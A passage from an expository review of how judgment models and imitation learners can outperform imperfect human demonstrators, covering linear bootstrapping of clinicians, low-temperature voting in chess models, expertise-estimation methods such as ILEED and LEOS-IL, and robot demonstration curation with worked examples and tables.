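For the typical psychologist, the model's accuracy is $0.68 \times 0.46 = 0.313$. To get the psychologist's own accuracy, multiply this by 0.77 to account for inconsistency, which leaves 0.241, then add $0.08 \times 0.888 \times 0.638 = 0.045$ for the departures from the linear model. The total is 0.286. (Goldberg reports 0.28; the difference is due to rounding.) Replacing the psychologist with the model therefore gains 0.072 by removing the inconsistency and loses the 0.045 that came from real skill in the departures.

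Setting the gain equal to the loss shows how much non-linear skill a judge needs in order to beat the model:

$$C > G\,\frac{R_e}{\sqrt{1-R_e^2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R_s}{1+R_s}}$$

The right-hand side is 0.13 for the typical psychologist, whose actual figure is only 0.08. For the averaged psychologist, the right-hand side is 0.09 and the actual figure is 0.13.

Modelling the averaged judge brought no gain because averaging 29 people's ratings of the same patient had already removed most of the random error, which is why $R_s$ rose from 0.77 to 0.89. Most of what a linear model could still remove was worth keeping. Both methods remove random error, and averaging did it better here, but it requires all 29 psychologists to rate every new patient, while the model needs them only once.

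The table also shows that neither method corrected much of the error in the psychologists' weights. A judge with the best weights would have $G = 1$, but averaging 29 psychologists raised $G$ only from 0.68 to 0.72. If their errors in weighting the scores had been unrelated, averaging would have brought $G$ much closer to 1, so most of the error was probably shared bias. A simple actuarial formula, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, reached an accuracy of 0.44.

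The psychologists' accuracy scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, so using the most accurate psychologist alone would have beaten averaging everyone. But Goldberg found no reliable way to identify that person without knowing the diagnoses. In particular, how consistently a psychologist followed a linear rule was unrelated to accuracy.

### Do the expert's weights matter?

Goldberg attributes the gain to the model recovering the judge's policy from inconsistent behaviour. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes points out that comparing the judge with the model cannot establish this, because every fixed formula is perfectly consistent and perhaps any sensible one would beat the judge.

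Dawes and Corrigan had tested this with random weights. They put all the cues on a common scale, fixed the sign of each weight so that every cue pointed in the right direction, and drew the sizes of the weights at random. They made 10,000 such formulas for each of five tasks. The figures are average correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear model |
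|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
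| Value of an ellipse, computed from its size, shape and shade | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges in every task. But they beat the random weights in only two of the five tasks, and lost to equal weights in all five. This happens because the output of a linear formula changes little when its weights change, as long as their signs stay the same. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.8, even though they put opposite emphasis on $X$ and $Y$.

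Dawes, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, suggests that models of judges may do well simply because almost any linear formula with the right signs does. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, later found similarly that random weights reliably outperformed experts in three hiring datasets totaling 847 cases, as long as the weights were applied consistently.

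In both explanations, the gain comes from consistency. They differ on whether the model's weights preserve any expertise, and on these figures the weights preserve little. An expert's skill may lie in recognizing the relevant features rather than in combining them. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

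Random weights also depend on people, who have to choose the cues and decide whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. People can do this for 11 questionnaire scores, but nobody can list the relevant features of a chess position or a paragraph of text and give each a sign, so a model has to learn these from the demonstrations. Dawes's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that a cloned judge has inherited wise weights, but random weights can't replace imitation in most of the tasks where people now use it.

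### How often the method works

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the algebra with evidence on how the quantities in it tend to vary together. "Bootstrapping" is psychologists' name for replacing a judge with a model of the judge. Camerer concluded that it improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so one can use it even without outcome data to check that it helps.

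Two later reviews broadly support this. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 sets of judgements from 78 papers. Average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and the judges were less consistent, as the equation implies. But about four-fifths of these tasks took place in laboratories, where the experimenter often made the right answer a linear function of the cues.

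In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) included only tasks that resembled real decisions. The model was ahead in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for experts (−0.07 to 0.10) includes zero. When they corrected for measurement error in a somewhat smaller set of tasks, the estimates rose to 0.17 for novices and 0.22 for experts. This reverses the order, so it is hard to say which group benefits more.

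Modelling experts will probably bring smaller gains. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, $C$ averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which means that experts' departures from a linear rule were more often correct than novices'. $C$ was also higher when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that the judges were using information that the researchers had not recorded. A model that drops these departures therefore loses the effect of that information as well as the judges' errors.

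The form of the model matters too. Dawes knew of one published exception to the general finding, a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the firms and their models about 72 per cent, and 77 per cent of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg noticed that many of the financial ratios were very skewed. After Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models to the same judgements, 72 per cent of the models beat their officers. Some of the officers' skill had ended up in the first models' error term, because a straight line through the raw ratios could not represent it.

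Researchers saw a similar effect in early work on behaviour cloning. In the early 1990s, they recorded people flying a simulated aircraft and trained decision trees to reproduce their control movements. The resulting autopilots flew more smoothly than the pilots, which became known as the clean-up effect. The usual explanation is that training pruned branches based on only a few examples, which removed many of the pilots' lapses of attention and the corrections that followed.

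### Low temperature as a vote

Averaging makes sense for ratings and for the position of a control stick, but not for chess moves. Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" for cases where a model earns a higher expected reward than the best of its demonstrators. Sampling from a mixture of equally weighted demonstrators cannot achieve this, because its expected reward is only the average of theirs. However, the policy does not have to sample from the mixture as it stands. Language models have a setting called the sampling temperature, $\tau$, which controls how strongly they favour their most probable output. In its usual form it raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

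$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{b}\pi(b \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities don't change. If one action is four times as probable as another, then at $\tau = 0.5$ it becomes 16 times as probable, and at $\tau = 0.1$ about a million times. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the policy always takes the most probable action. In a model of many people's behaviour, that is the action with the most support among them. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the action needs only more support than any other single option.

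In an invented position, the experts choose the best move 40 per cent of the time. In one version, the other 60 per cent is spread evenly over six blunders. In another, 45 per cent goes to one tempting blunder and the remaining 15 per cent to five others. The table gives the probability that the policy plays the best move.

| Temperature | Six scattered blunders | One shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
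| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The experts are equally good in both versions, and so is the policy at temperature 1. At temperature zero, the policy is always right in the first version and always wrong in the second. At 0.5 it does slightly better than at 1 even in the second version, because the rare blunders disappear before the shared one takes over. The moves alone don't show which version applies. Voting suppresses minority moves whether they are correct or careless, so someone who sees 45 per cent of experts play one move and 40 per cent another needs some other reason to prefer the second, such as knowing that the stronger players chose it.

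Even when the best action is the most popular, there must be enough data to show it. With $n$ independent records of a situation, the observed gap between two actions with true shares $p$ and $q$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p+q-(p-q)^2}{n}}$$

The gap between shares of 40 and 10 per cent is about two standard errors with 18 records, but the gap between 40 and 35 per cent takes about 1,200 records to reach that size.

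In one of two special cases from Zhang and colleagues, a single expert knows the best action but chooses at random some fraction $\rho$ of the time. The best action remains the most probable for any $\rho$ below 1, so a policy sampled at low temperature recovers it every time, even if most of the expert's choices are random. This correction is like Goldberg's but uses the most common choice instead of the average. It removes the expert's random errors but keeps any habit the expert follows more than half the time.

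In the other case, each of $k$ experts is perfect in one area and guesses at random everywhere else. With five experts and 20 possible actions, one expert knows the best action in any situation and the other four guess. The best action gets a probability of $\frac{1}{5} + \frac{4}{5}\times\frac{1}{20} = 0.24$, and each of the other 19 gets 0.04. The vote is therefore always right, but only because random guesses are spread evenly across the actions instead of agreeing on a wrong one.

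### Chess models that beat their teachers

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained separate chess models on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. They played each model against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings, for 100 games per setting. They varied the temperature from 0.001 to 1.5 and converted the results into ratings on the Lichess scale.

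At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives the first model's rating as about 1450. The first model was therefore rated about 450 to 500 points above the best players in its training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

Most chess positions after the opening occur only once in the data, so there usually aren't several players' moves to average for the same position. As with Goldberg's patients, the averaging has to be done across similar cases. The network learns which positions to treat as similar, and plots of its internal activity suggest that it arranges them partly by who is winning. A network can represent far more complicated patterns than a weighted sum of 11 scores, so less of the players' skill should be averaged out along with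 their errors.

Zhang and colleagues also examined where the improvement came from. They took 100 games played at a temperature of 0.001 by the model trained on the weakest players. For every move, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

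Part of this improvement may come from suppressing the model's own random errors, since a lower temperature reduces these as well as the errors it copied. The model's own errors include illegal moves that no human in the data played. These mattered because the models were not given the rules and lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. This affects the comparison between temperatures, but not the main result that a model trained on games by players rated below 1000 plays at a level well above that.

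Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to improve to less diverse data. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player with random errors added, but a 1500 player does not differ from a 2000 player in the same way. The stronger player would then have knowledge that hardly anyone in the data has, and a vote cannot supply it. As evidence, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found that the variety fell as the rating cap rose.

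This evidence is rather thin. It rests on three datasets, and the positions that recur that often come mostly from the opening and the endgame, while the decisive blunders may well happen in the middlegame. Players might also vary less because they more often agree on good moves. The two models that improved both stopped at about 1500, which may be the limit for a model of this size without the board as input. A larger model trained on the same games up to 1500 would help distinguish these explanations.

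The other experiments in the paper are consistent with the theory but provide less evidence about people. In a simulation, five experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. Language models also answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at low temperature, though this does not show that they surpassed the people who wrote their training text.

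### A hundred experts who know a fifth of the facts

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an imitator can outperform its demonstrators. In skill denoising, the demonstrators make different errors, and a vote removes them. In skill selection, the demonstrators know different subjects, and the model learns each subject from those who know it. In skill generalisation, the model combines facts from several demonstrators to answer a question that none of them could.

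They tested all three with simulated experts. They took a large network of facts with the structure of Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that the model could not already know the answers. For the denoising test, each expert was right about a random fraction of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others, such as the wrong person or country. The experts wrote short paragraphs of plain sentences, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million of these paragraphs.

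With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer and the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, so the right answer is easily the most common. Accuracy depended on having enough experts, because with only five, about one would be right and the other four would probably each give a different wrong answer, leaving the right answer with little or no lead.

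The result shows how well voting can work when errors are independent, as they were here because the program drew each false belief separately. Real experts may share errors because they read the same textbooks and train under the same teachers. Averaging 29 of Goldberg's psychologists did little to correct the weights they gave to the scores.

Skill selection can work even when the people who do not know a subject share the same misconception. What it needs is that people write more about the subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each is right 60 per cent of the time overall. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, then a model that samples from the mixture at temperature 1 is right with probability

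$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

on both subjects. It beats both experts without any voting. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof, which assumes that everyone contributes equally in every situation. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts $a$ and $b$, a model can beat both in this way only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

where $r$ is an expert's expected reward on a question and $g$ is that expert's share of the text about it. In other words, the better-informed expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it.

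The experiment varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts who kept to what they knew, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. Outside a simulation, people may write a lot about subjects they do not understand, and a model could then select the wrong people just as easily.

Skill generalisation was harder. One expert might know which town a singer comes from, and another which country the town is in. A model trained on both must combine these facts to name the singer's country. Llama 3.2, a model with a billion parameters, answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a shortcut based on which answers were common. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised this to 37 per cent, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60 per cent.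 A model can therefore outperform its demonstrators by combining their knowledge, without correcting their mistakes.

### When wording splits the vote

Voting is easy with chess moves and one-word answers because two people who agree produce the same output. In ordinary writing, people who agree may use different words. A language model generates one word at a time, so at temperature zero it picks the most popular next word at each step, which may not lead to the most popular answer.

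Suppose 60 per cent of annotators answer a question correctly but begin with six different words, with 10 per cent of annotators using each. The other 40 per cent share a mistake and all begin with the same word. At temperature zero, a model trained on these answers starts with the word that leads to the mistake, because harmless differences in style have made each correct opening less common. One remedy is to sample many complete answers at a higher temperature, group those that mean the same thing and choose the largest group. The correct answer then wins by 60 to 40. But a person or another model has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and the demonstrations do not contain that information.

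## Estimating how skilled each demonstrator is

An ordinary vote gives a beginner's move as much weight as a master's. It would make sense to give skilled demonstrators more weight, but few datasets record how skilled each demonstrator is. (Chess servers, which rate every player, are an exception.) Many datasets do record who produced each demonstration, and several methods use this to estimate skill from the demonstrations alone. Other methods use the effect of each demonstration on the robot that learns from it.

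### Weighting votes without an answer key

This problem is older than most work on imitation learning. Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated the error rates of people who had judged the same cases, without knowing the right answers. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, note that researchers later applied similar approaches to labels for large sets of images. The method alternates between two steps:

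1. Estimate the true answers, at first by a simple vote, and count how often each annotator departs from them.
2. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, with more weight on annotators who err less often.

The new answers give new error rates, and so on until neither changes.

For a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand, the right weights have a simple form. If annotators err independently and annotator $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, each vote should count in proportion to its log-odds:

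$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their weights are about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the first says yes and the other two say no, the total is 1.39 in favour of yes, which means odds of 4 to 1. It would take six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote the first. A simple majority of the three would be right 79 per cent of the time, while the weighted vote is right 90 per cent because it always matches the first annotator's answer.

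The accuracies themselves come from how often the annotators agree. Write $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If errors are independent, annotators $i$ and $j$ agree with probability $(1 + a_i a_j)/2$. In the example, the first annotator agrees with each of the others 58 per cent of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52 per cent of the time. This gives $a_1a_2 = a_1a_3 = 0.16$ and $a_2a_3 = 0.04$, so

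$$a_1^2 = \frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3} = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

and $a_1 = 0.8$, which is an accuracy of 0.9. But $-0.8$ is also a solution. Annotators with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would agree exactly as often as these three do, so one has to assume that most annotators do better than chance.

Agreement can also be mistaken for skill. Suppose the two weaker annotators learned from the same faulty manual. Each is still right 60 per cent of the time, but they now agree with each other 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation then estimates the first annotator's accuracy at 0.59 and that of the other two at 0.95, so it ranks the best annotator last. When the other two both disagree with the first, the first is right in 85 per cent of cases, but the weighted vote favours their answer. With only three annotators, the agreement rates would not reveal the problem.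 With more, the problem may be detectable because no set of accuracies fits the rates.

The full method handles a personal bias better because it estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. Suppose a doctor calls 30 per cent of mild cases severe but never calls a severe case mild. A case she calls "mild" must then be mild, while a judgement of "severe" multiplies the odds that the case is severe by only $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$. The method can therefore correct for her bias without discarding her judgements, if other people have judged the same cases.

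### ILEED

Beliaev and colleagues point out that in imitation learning, demonstrators may never face the same situations, each action affects which situation comes next, and there may be several good actions. Their method, ILEED, assumes that there is one good policy, which every demonstrator follows imperfectly. Training estimates this policy and each demonstrator's skill at the same time.

A neural network turns each situation $s$ into a short list of numbers, $f(s)$, which represent how much the situation calls for various skills. Each demonstrator $i$ has a matching list, $\omega_i$, for how good they are at each skill. (Nobody names the skills; training finds whatever numbers fit the data.) Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the results and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1 gives the demonstrator's expertise in that situation:

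$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big)$$

The predicted behaviour of demonstrator $i$ is then a mixture of the good policy $\pi$ and a random choice among the $|A|$ possible actions:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

For continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, low expertise instead widens the spread of actions around the good ones. Training adjusts $\pi$, $f$ and the $\omega$'s together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every $\rho_i$ were 1, this would be ordinary behaviour cloning.

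The formula makes training depend less on unskilled demonstrators. Suppose there are 20 possible actions and the current policy gives one of them a probability of 10 per cent. If someone with expertise 0.9 takes that action, the probability that it came from the good policy rather than a random choice is $0.09/(0.09+0.005) \approx 0.95$. If someone with expertise 0.1 takes it, the probability is $0.01/(0.01+0.045) \approx 0.18$. The first person's action therefore affects the policy about five times as much.

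Good but varied behaviour can look like poor skill. Suppose there are two possible actions and every demonstrator chooses the first 60 per cent of the time. Both actions could be good and the demonstrators fully expert with a 60/40 policy, or only the first could be good and everyone could have an expertise of 0.2, since $0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6$. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can still find the right policy if it has the correct $f$ and the skills needed in different situations overlap in a suitable way. A false explanation then has to fit many situations at once, which becomes harder as the number of demonstrators grows. In practice, $f$ also has to be learned from the data.

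ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7 per cent. The clearest gains came in simulations that matched its assumptions. In a game where an agent must avoid moving obstacles, nine of ten simulated demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behaviour cloning.

The results on human data are less clear. In a simulated task called Square, six people steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. The dataset, from a collection called Robomimic, labels two operators "better", two "okay" and two "worse". The table gives the success rates of robots trained on different combinations of these operators' demonstrations, using a form of behaviour cloning that keeps a memory of earlier steps.

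| Operators in the training data | Behaviour cloning (%) | ILEED (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All | 78.0 | 78.0 |

ILEED gained about 7 points when both operators had similar skill and nothing on the full mixture. If it worked mainly by telling good operators from bad ones, it should have helped most when the data mixed the two. It may have helped mostly by allowing for random error. These are averages of only three runs, so the pattern could also be partly chance.

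Beliaev and colleagues also applied ILEED to king-and-pawn endgames from Lichess. They divided the players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator. The estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, so ILEED ordered the groups correctly without using the ratings. But the top two groups differed by only 0.0001, even though each estimate pooled games from a fifth of the players. Ranking individuals from a few games each would be much harder.

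In all these experiments, ILEED estimated a single level of expertise for each demonstrator, because letting expertise vary by situation did not improve the results. Letting it vary mattered in a final simulation with three tasks in a row and three demonstrators, each skilled at one task and almost random at the others. The best demonstrator averaged a reward of 0.44, while ILEED averaged 0.70. When all three demonstrators were skilled at every task, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

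### LEOS-IL

People who perform badly rarely act at random. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, make this criticism of ILEED and propose a method, LEOS-IL, that replaces random behaviour with an unknown bad policy. Let $d_i(s,a)$ be how often demonstrator $i$'s data contain action $a$ in situation $s$. The method assumes that

$$d_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, d^{+}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\, d^{-}(s,a)$$

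where $d^{+}$ is the corresponding frequency for the best policy, $d^{-}$ is that for the bad one, and $\alpha_i$ is the demonstrator's expertise. Everyone draws on the same good and bad behaviour, and people differ only in how much of each they show.

Under this assumption, knowing who tends to take an action gives evidence of whether it is good. LEOS-IL therefore trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each recorded action. Let $q$ be the probability that an action is good, if good and bad actions are equally common beforehand, and let $\mu_i$ be demonstrator $i$'s share of the data. Then the probability that demonstrator $i$ produced the action is

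$$P(i \mid s,a) = \frac{\mu_i\,[\alpha_i q + (1-\alpha_i)(1-q)]}{\sum_j \mu_j\,[\alpha_j q + (1-\alpha_j)(1-q)]}$$

Suppose two demonstrators contribute equally and have expertise 0.9 and 0.1. The probability that the first one took an action with optimality score $q$ is $0.1 + 0.8q$, so if the classifier gives the first demonstrator a probability of 0.7, then $q = 0.75$. In practice, the network outputs $q$, the formula converts it into a prediction of who acted, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.

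The conversion requires the expertise levels, which nobody knows at the start. LEOS-IL finds them by alternating, much as Dawid and Skene's method does:

1. Give each demonstrator a random expertise between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the network with these values, then label every action with $q$ above 0.5 as good.
3. Set each demonstrator's expertise to the share of their actions labelled good, and return to step 2.

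Sometimes this goes wrong and everyone ends up with nearly the same expertise. LEOS-IL then starts again with new random values.

The method can also mistake the good policy for the bad one, because the formula for the mixture gives exactly the same data if the two policies are swapped and every $\alpha_i$ is replaced with $1-\alpha_i$. This is the same problem as with the three annotators, but here it isn't safe to assume that most behaviour is good. LEOS-IL therefore has an expert check the labels of five actions, and reverses all the labels if most of the five are wrong. Checking one action worked about as well as checking five. In a second stage, the learner practises in a simulator with the scores as its reward, and its attempts help to refine the scores.

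Pan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated bodies that learn to move. They built six artificial demonstrators from two versions of a policy trained with the true reward, an early, poor one and the final, good one. Each demonstrator consisted of 5,000 recorded actions, mixed from the two versions in set proportions. The good version's share ranged from 10 to 90 per cent in one test and from 5 to 15 per cent in the other. The table compares the method's average rewards with those of ILEED and GAIL, an older method that also trains in the simulator, aiming to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the demonstrations.

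| Body | Good share of each demonstrator's data | ILEED | GAIL, all data | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10–90% | 1,428 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 10–90% | 1,526 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 10–90% | 17 | 77 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 10–90% | 440 | 949 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 5–15% | 1,377 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 5–15% | 3,768 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
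| Swimmer | 5–15% | 34 | 37 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 5–15% | 605 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL scored close to GAIL trained only on the good actions, and sometimes higher, even though LEOS-IL had no labels showing which actions were good. The comparison with ILEED is less fair, because ILEED learns only from recordings and doesn't try actions in the environment. ILEED's scores also depend on when training stops. The table averages the last five saved versions of each policy, but the best version of ILEED's Swimmer policy in the first test scored 345, more than LEOS-IL.

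In the first test, LEOS-IL's estimates of expertise were off by less than 0.004 on average. In the second, it ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated all of them. For Ant, it estimated 15 to 25 per cent when the true values were 5 to 15 per cent. About half of the actions it had labelled good were bad, and the second stage corrected most of these.

This correction relied on information that a real user would not have. During practice, LEOS-IL treats a fixed share of the highest-scoring actions as good, and the researchers set this share to the true figure. When they used 20 per cent for Ant instead of the true 10 per cent, the reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757. Setting the share too low did much less harm, as 5 per cent still gave 5,888.

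### How these models treat a stable habit

Neither method has a place for a stable bias that belongs to one person. Take a situation with 20 possible actions, in which one demonstrator always makes the same mistake and the others always act correctly. There are two ways for ILEED to fit this. One is to give this person an expertise of zero, but a random choice would produce that particular mistake only 1 time in 20. The other is to treat the mistake as a legitimate alternative and include it in the shared policy. If this is the only situation and everyone contributes equally, the second option fits better with up to seven demonstrators, and the first with eight or more. With three demonstrators, the policy would therefore make the mistake a third of the time, just as behaviour cloning would. (A low sampling temperature would still produce the correct action, because most people chose it.)

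ILEED can overrate demonstrators who merely agree with each other, as with the annotators who shared a manual. If nine out of ten people make the same mistake, ILEED gives the tenth, who acts correctly, an expertise of zero. It then does worse than behaviour cloning, which would still give the correct action a probability of 10 per cent.

Personal habits cause a different problem for LEOS-IL, because its score depends only on who tends to take an action. In the example with expertise 0.9 and 0.1, any action that only the first demonstrator takes gets the highest possible score, whether it reflects real skill, a bad habit or a harmless preference. A good action that only the second demonstrator takes gets the lowest score. Checking five labels would not fix this, because the check can only reverse every label at once.

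Pan and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem, because all six simulated demonstrators drew on the same two policies and had no habits of their own. People do have such habits, and Geva and colleagues' classifier recognised some annotators from the way they wrote questions. A network trained on human data to predict who acted would therefore probably learn a good deal of style along with skill.

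### Selecting demonstrations by their effect on the robot

Robot researchers can also observe whether the trained robot succeeds. The following methods use these outcomes, or a few trusted examples, only to choose which demonstrations to copy. They do not train the robot on rewards.

In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) first train a robot on all the demonstrations and have it attempt the task at several points during training. A small classifier then learns to tell successful attempts from failed ones by the robot's position. Their method, Demo-SCORE, drops demonstrations that look like the failures and trains a new policy on the rest. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, this raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points. In a simulated task, ten attempts at each of several stages of training were enough to raise success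 from 80 to 92 per cent.

All the original demonstrations in these tasks succeeded, but Demo-SCORE tended to remove those in which a person gripped a pen by the edge of its cap or approached a strawberry from above, which worked for the person but not for the robot. The method therefore measures how well the robot can reproduce what the demonstrator did, rather than the demonstrator's skill. This is more useful for training, but it may underrate a skilled person whose technique is hard to copy.

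Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the effect of each demonstration separately. For every action the robot takes, an influence function estimates how much more likely that action would become if training gave a certain demonstration slightly more weight. CUPID adds up these effects over many attempts, counting successes as positive and failures as negative:

$$\text{score}(\xi) \propto \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

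Here $\xi$ is a demonstration, $\tau$ is an attempt by the robot, $R$ is 1 for success and $-1$ for failure, and $I$ is the estimated influence. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the robot more likely to take the actions that led to failure.

In one test of CUPID, a real robot had to push a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest lifted it into position first. After a change in the bin's weight distribution meant that sliding no longer worked, a robot trained on all the demonstrations failed every time, but it succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of attempts when trained on those selected with CUPID. A rival method that prefers consistent, predictable demonstrations failed to correct the imbalance between sliding and lifting, because the lifting demonstrations varied more.

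Agia and colleagues also used human data from Robomimic. The rival method selected demonstrations from operators labeled as more skilled, but robots trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. Knowing every operator's skill might therefore not be enough to choose the best training set. For example, a mediocre operator may show how to recover from a bad grip that an expert never gets into.

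More recent methods need fewer trials with the robot. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) replaces these trials with a small set of trusted demonstrations. For each recorded action, they compare the direction in which it would change the network's weights with the directions for the trusted actions, and keep the closest match. In simulation, they mostly tested whether this could separate successful from failed demonstrations, which is easier than judging degrees of skill.

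*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PICKER, a method that requires no training during selection. It starts with a robot policy that already has general training and measures the policy's errors on a few trusted demonstrations. It then favours other demonstrations where the policy errs in the same direction in similar situations, since training on these should correct the same errors. On three Robomimic tasks, 76 per cent of the demonstrations PICKER selected came from "better" operators, compared with 30 per cent under random selection. Robots trained on PICKER's selections succeeded 58.2 per cent of the time, compared with 40.9 per cent for random selections. Selecting by visual similarity worked almost as well, at 57.3 per cent.

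PICKER is also more repeatable. Two runs with different random seeds produced sets that overlapped by 90 per cent, compared with 40 to 55 per cent for three methods that train a model to select demonstrations. If a method picks quite different demonstrations each time, its scores cannot measure quality very precisely.

### Selection against training on everything

A method for selecting demonstrations can do better than random selection without doing better than training on all the data. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods with both, using Robomimic demonstrations from operators of mixed skill. The table shows success rates on the Square task with 300 demonstrations. Training on all of them gave 79.7 per cent.

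| Selection rule | Keeping 25% | Keeping 50% | Keeping 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Shortest demonstrations | 63.0 | 76.5 | 80.4 |
| CUPID (their own version) | 62.8 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| Most varied demonstrations | 41.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

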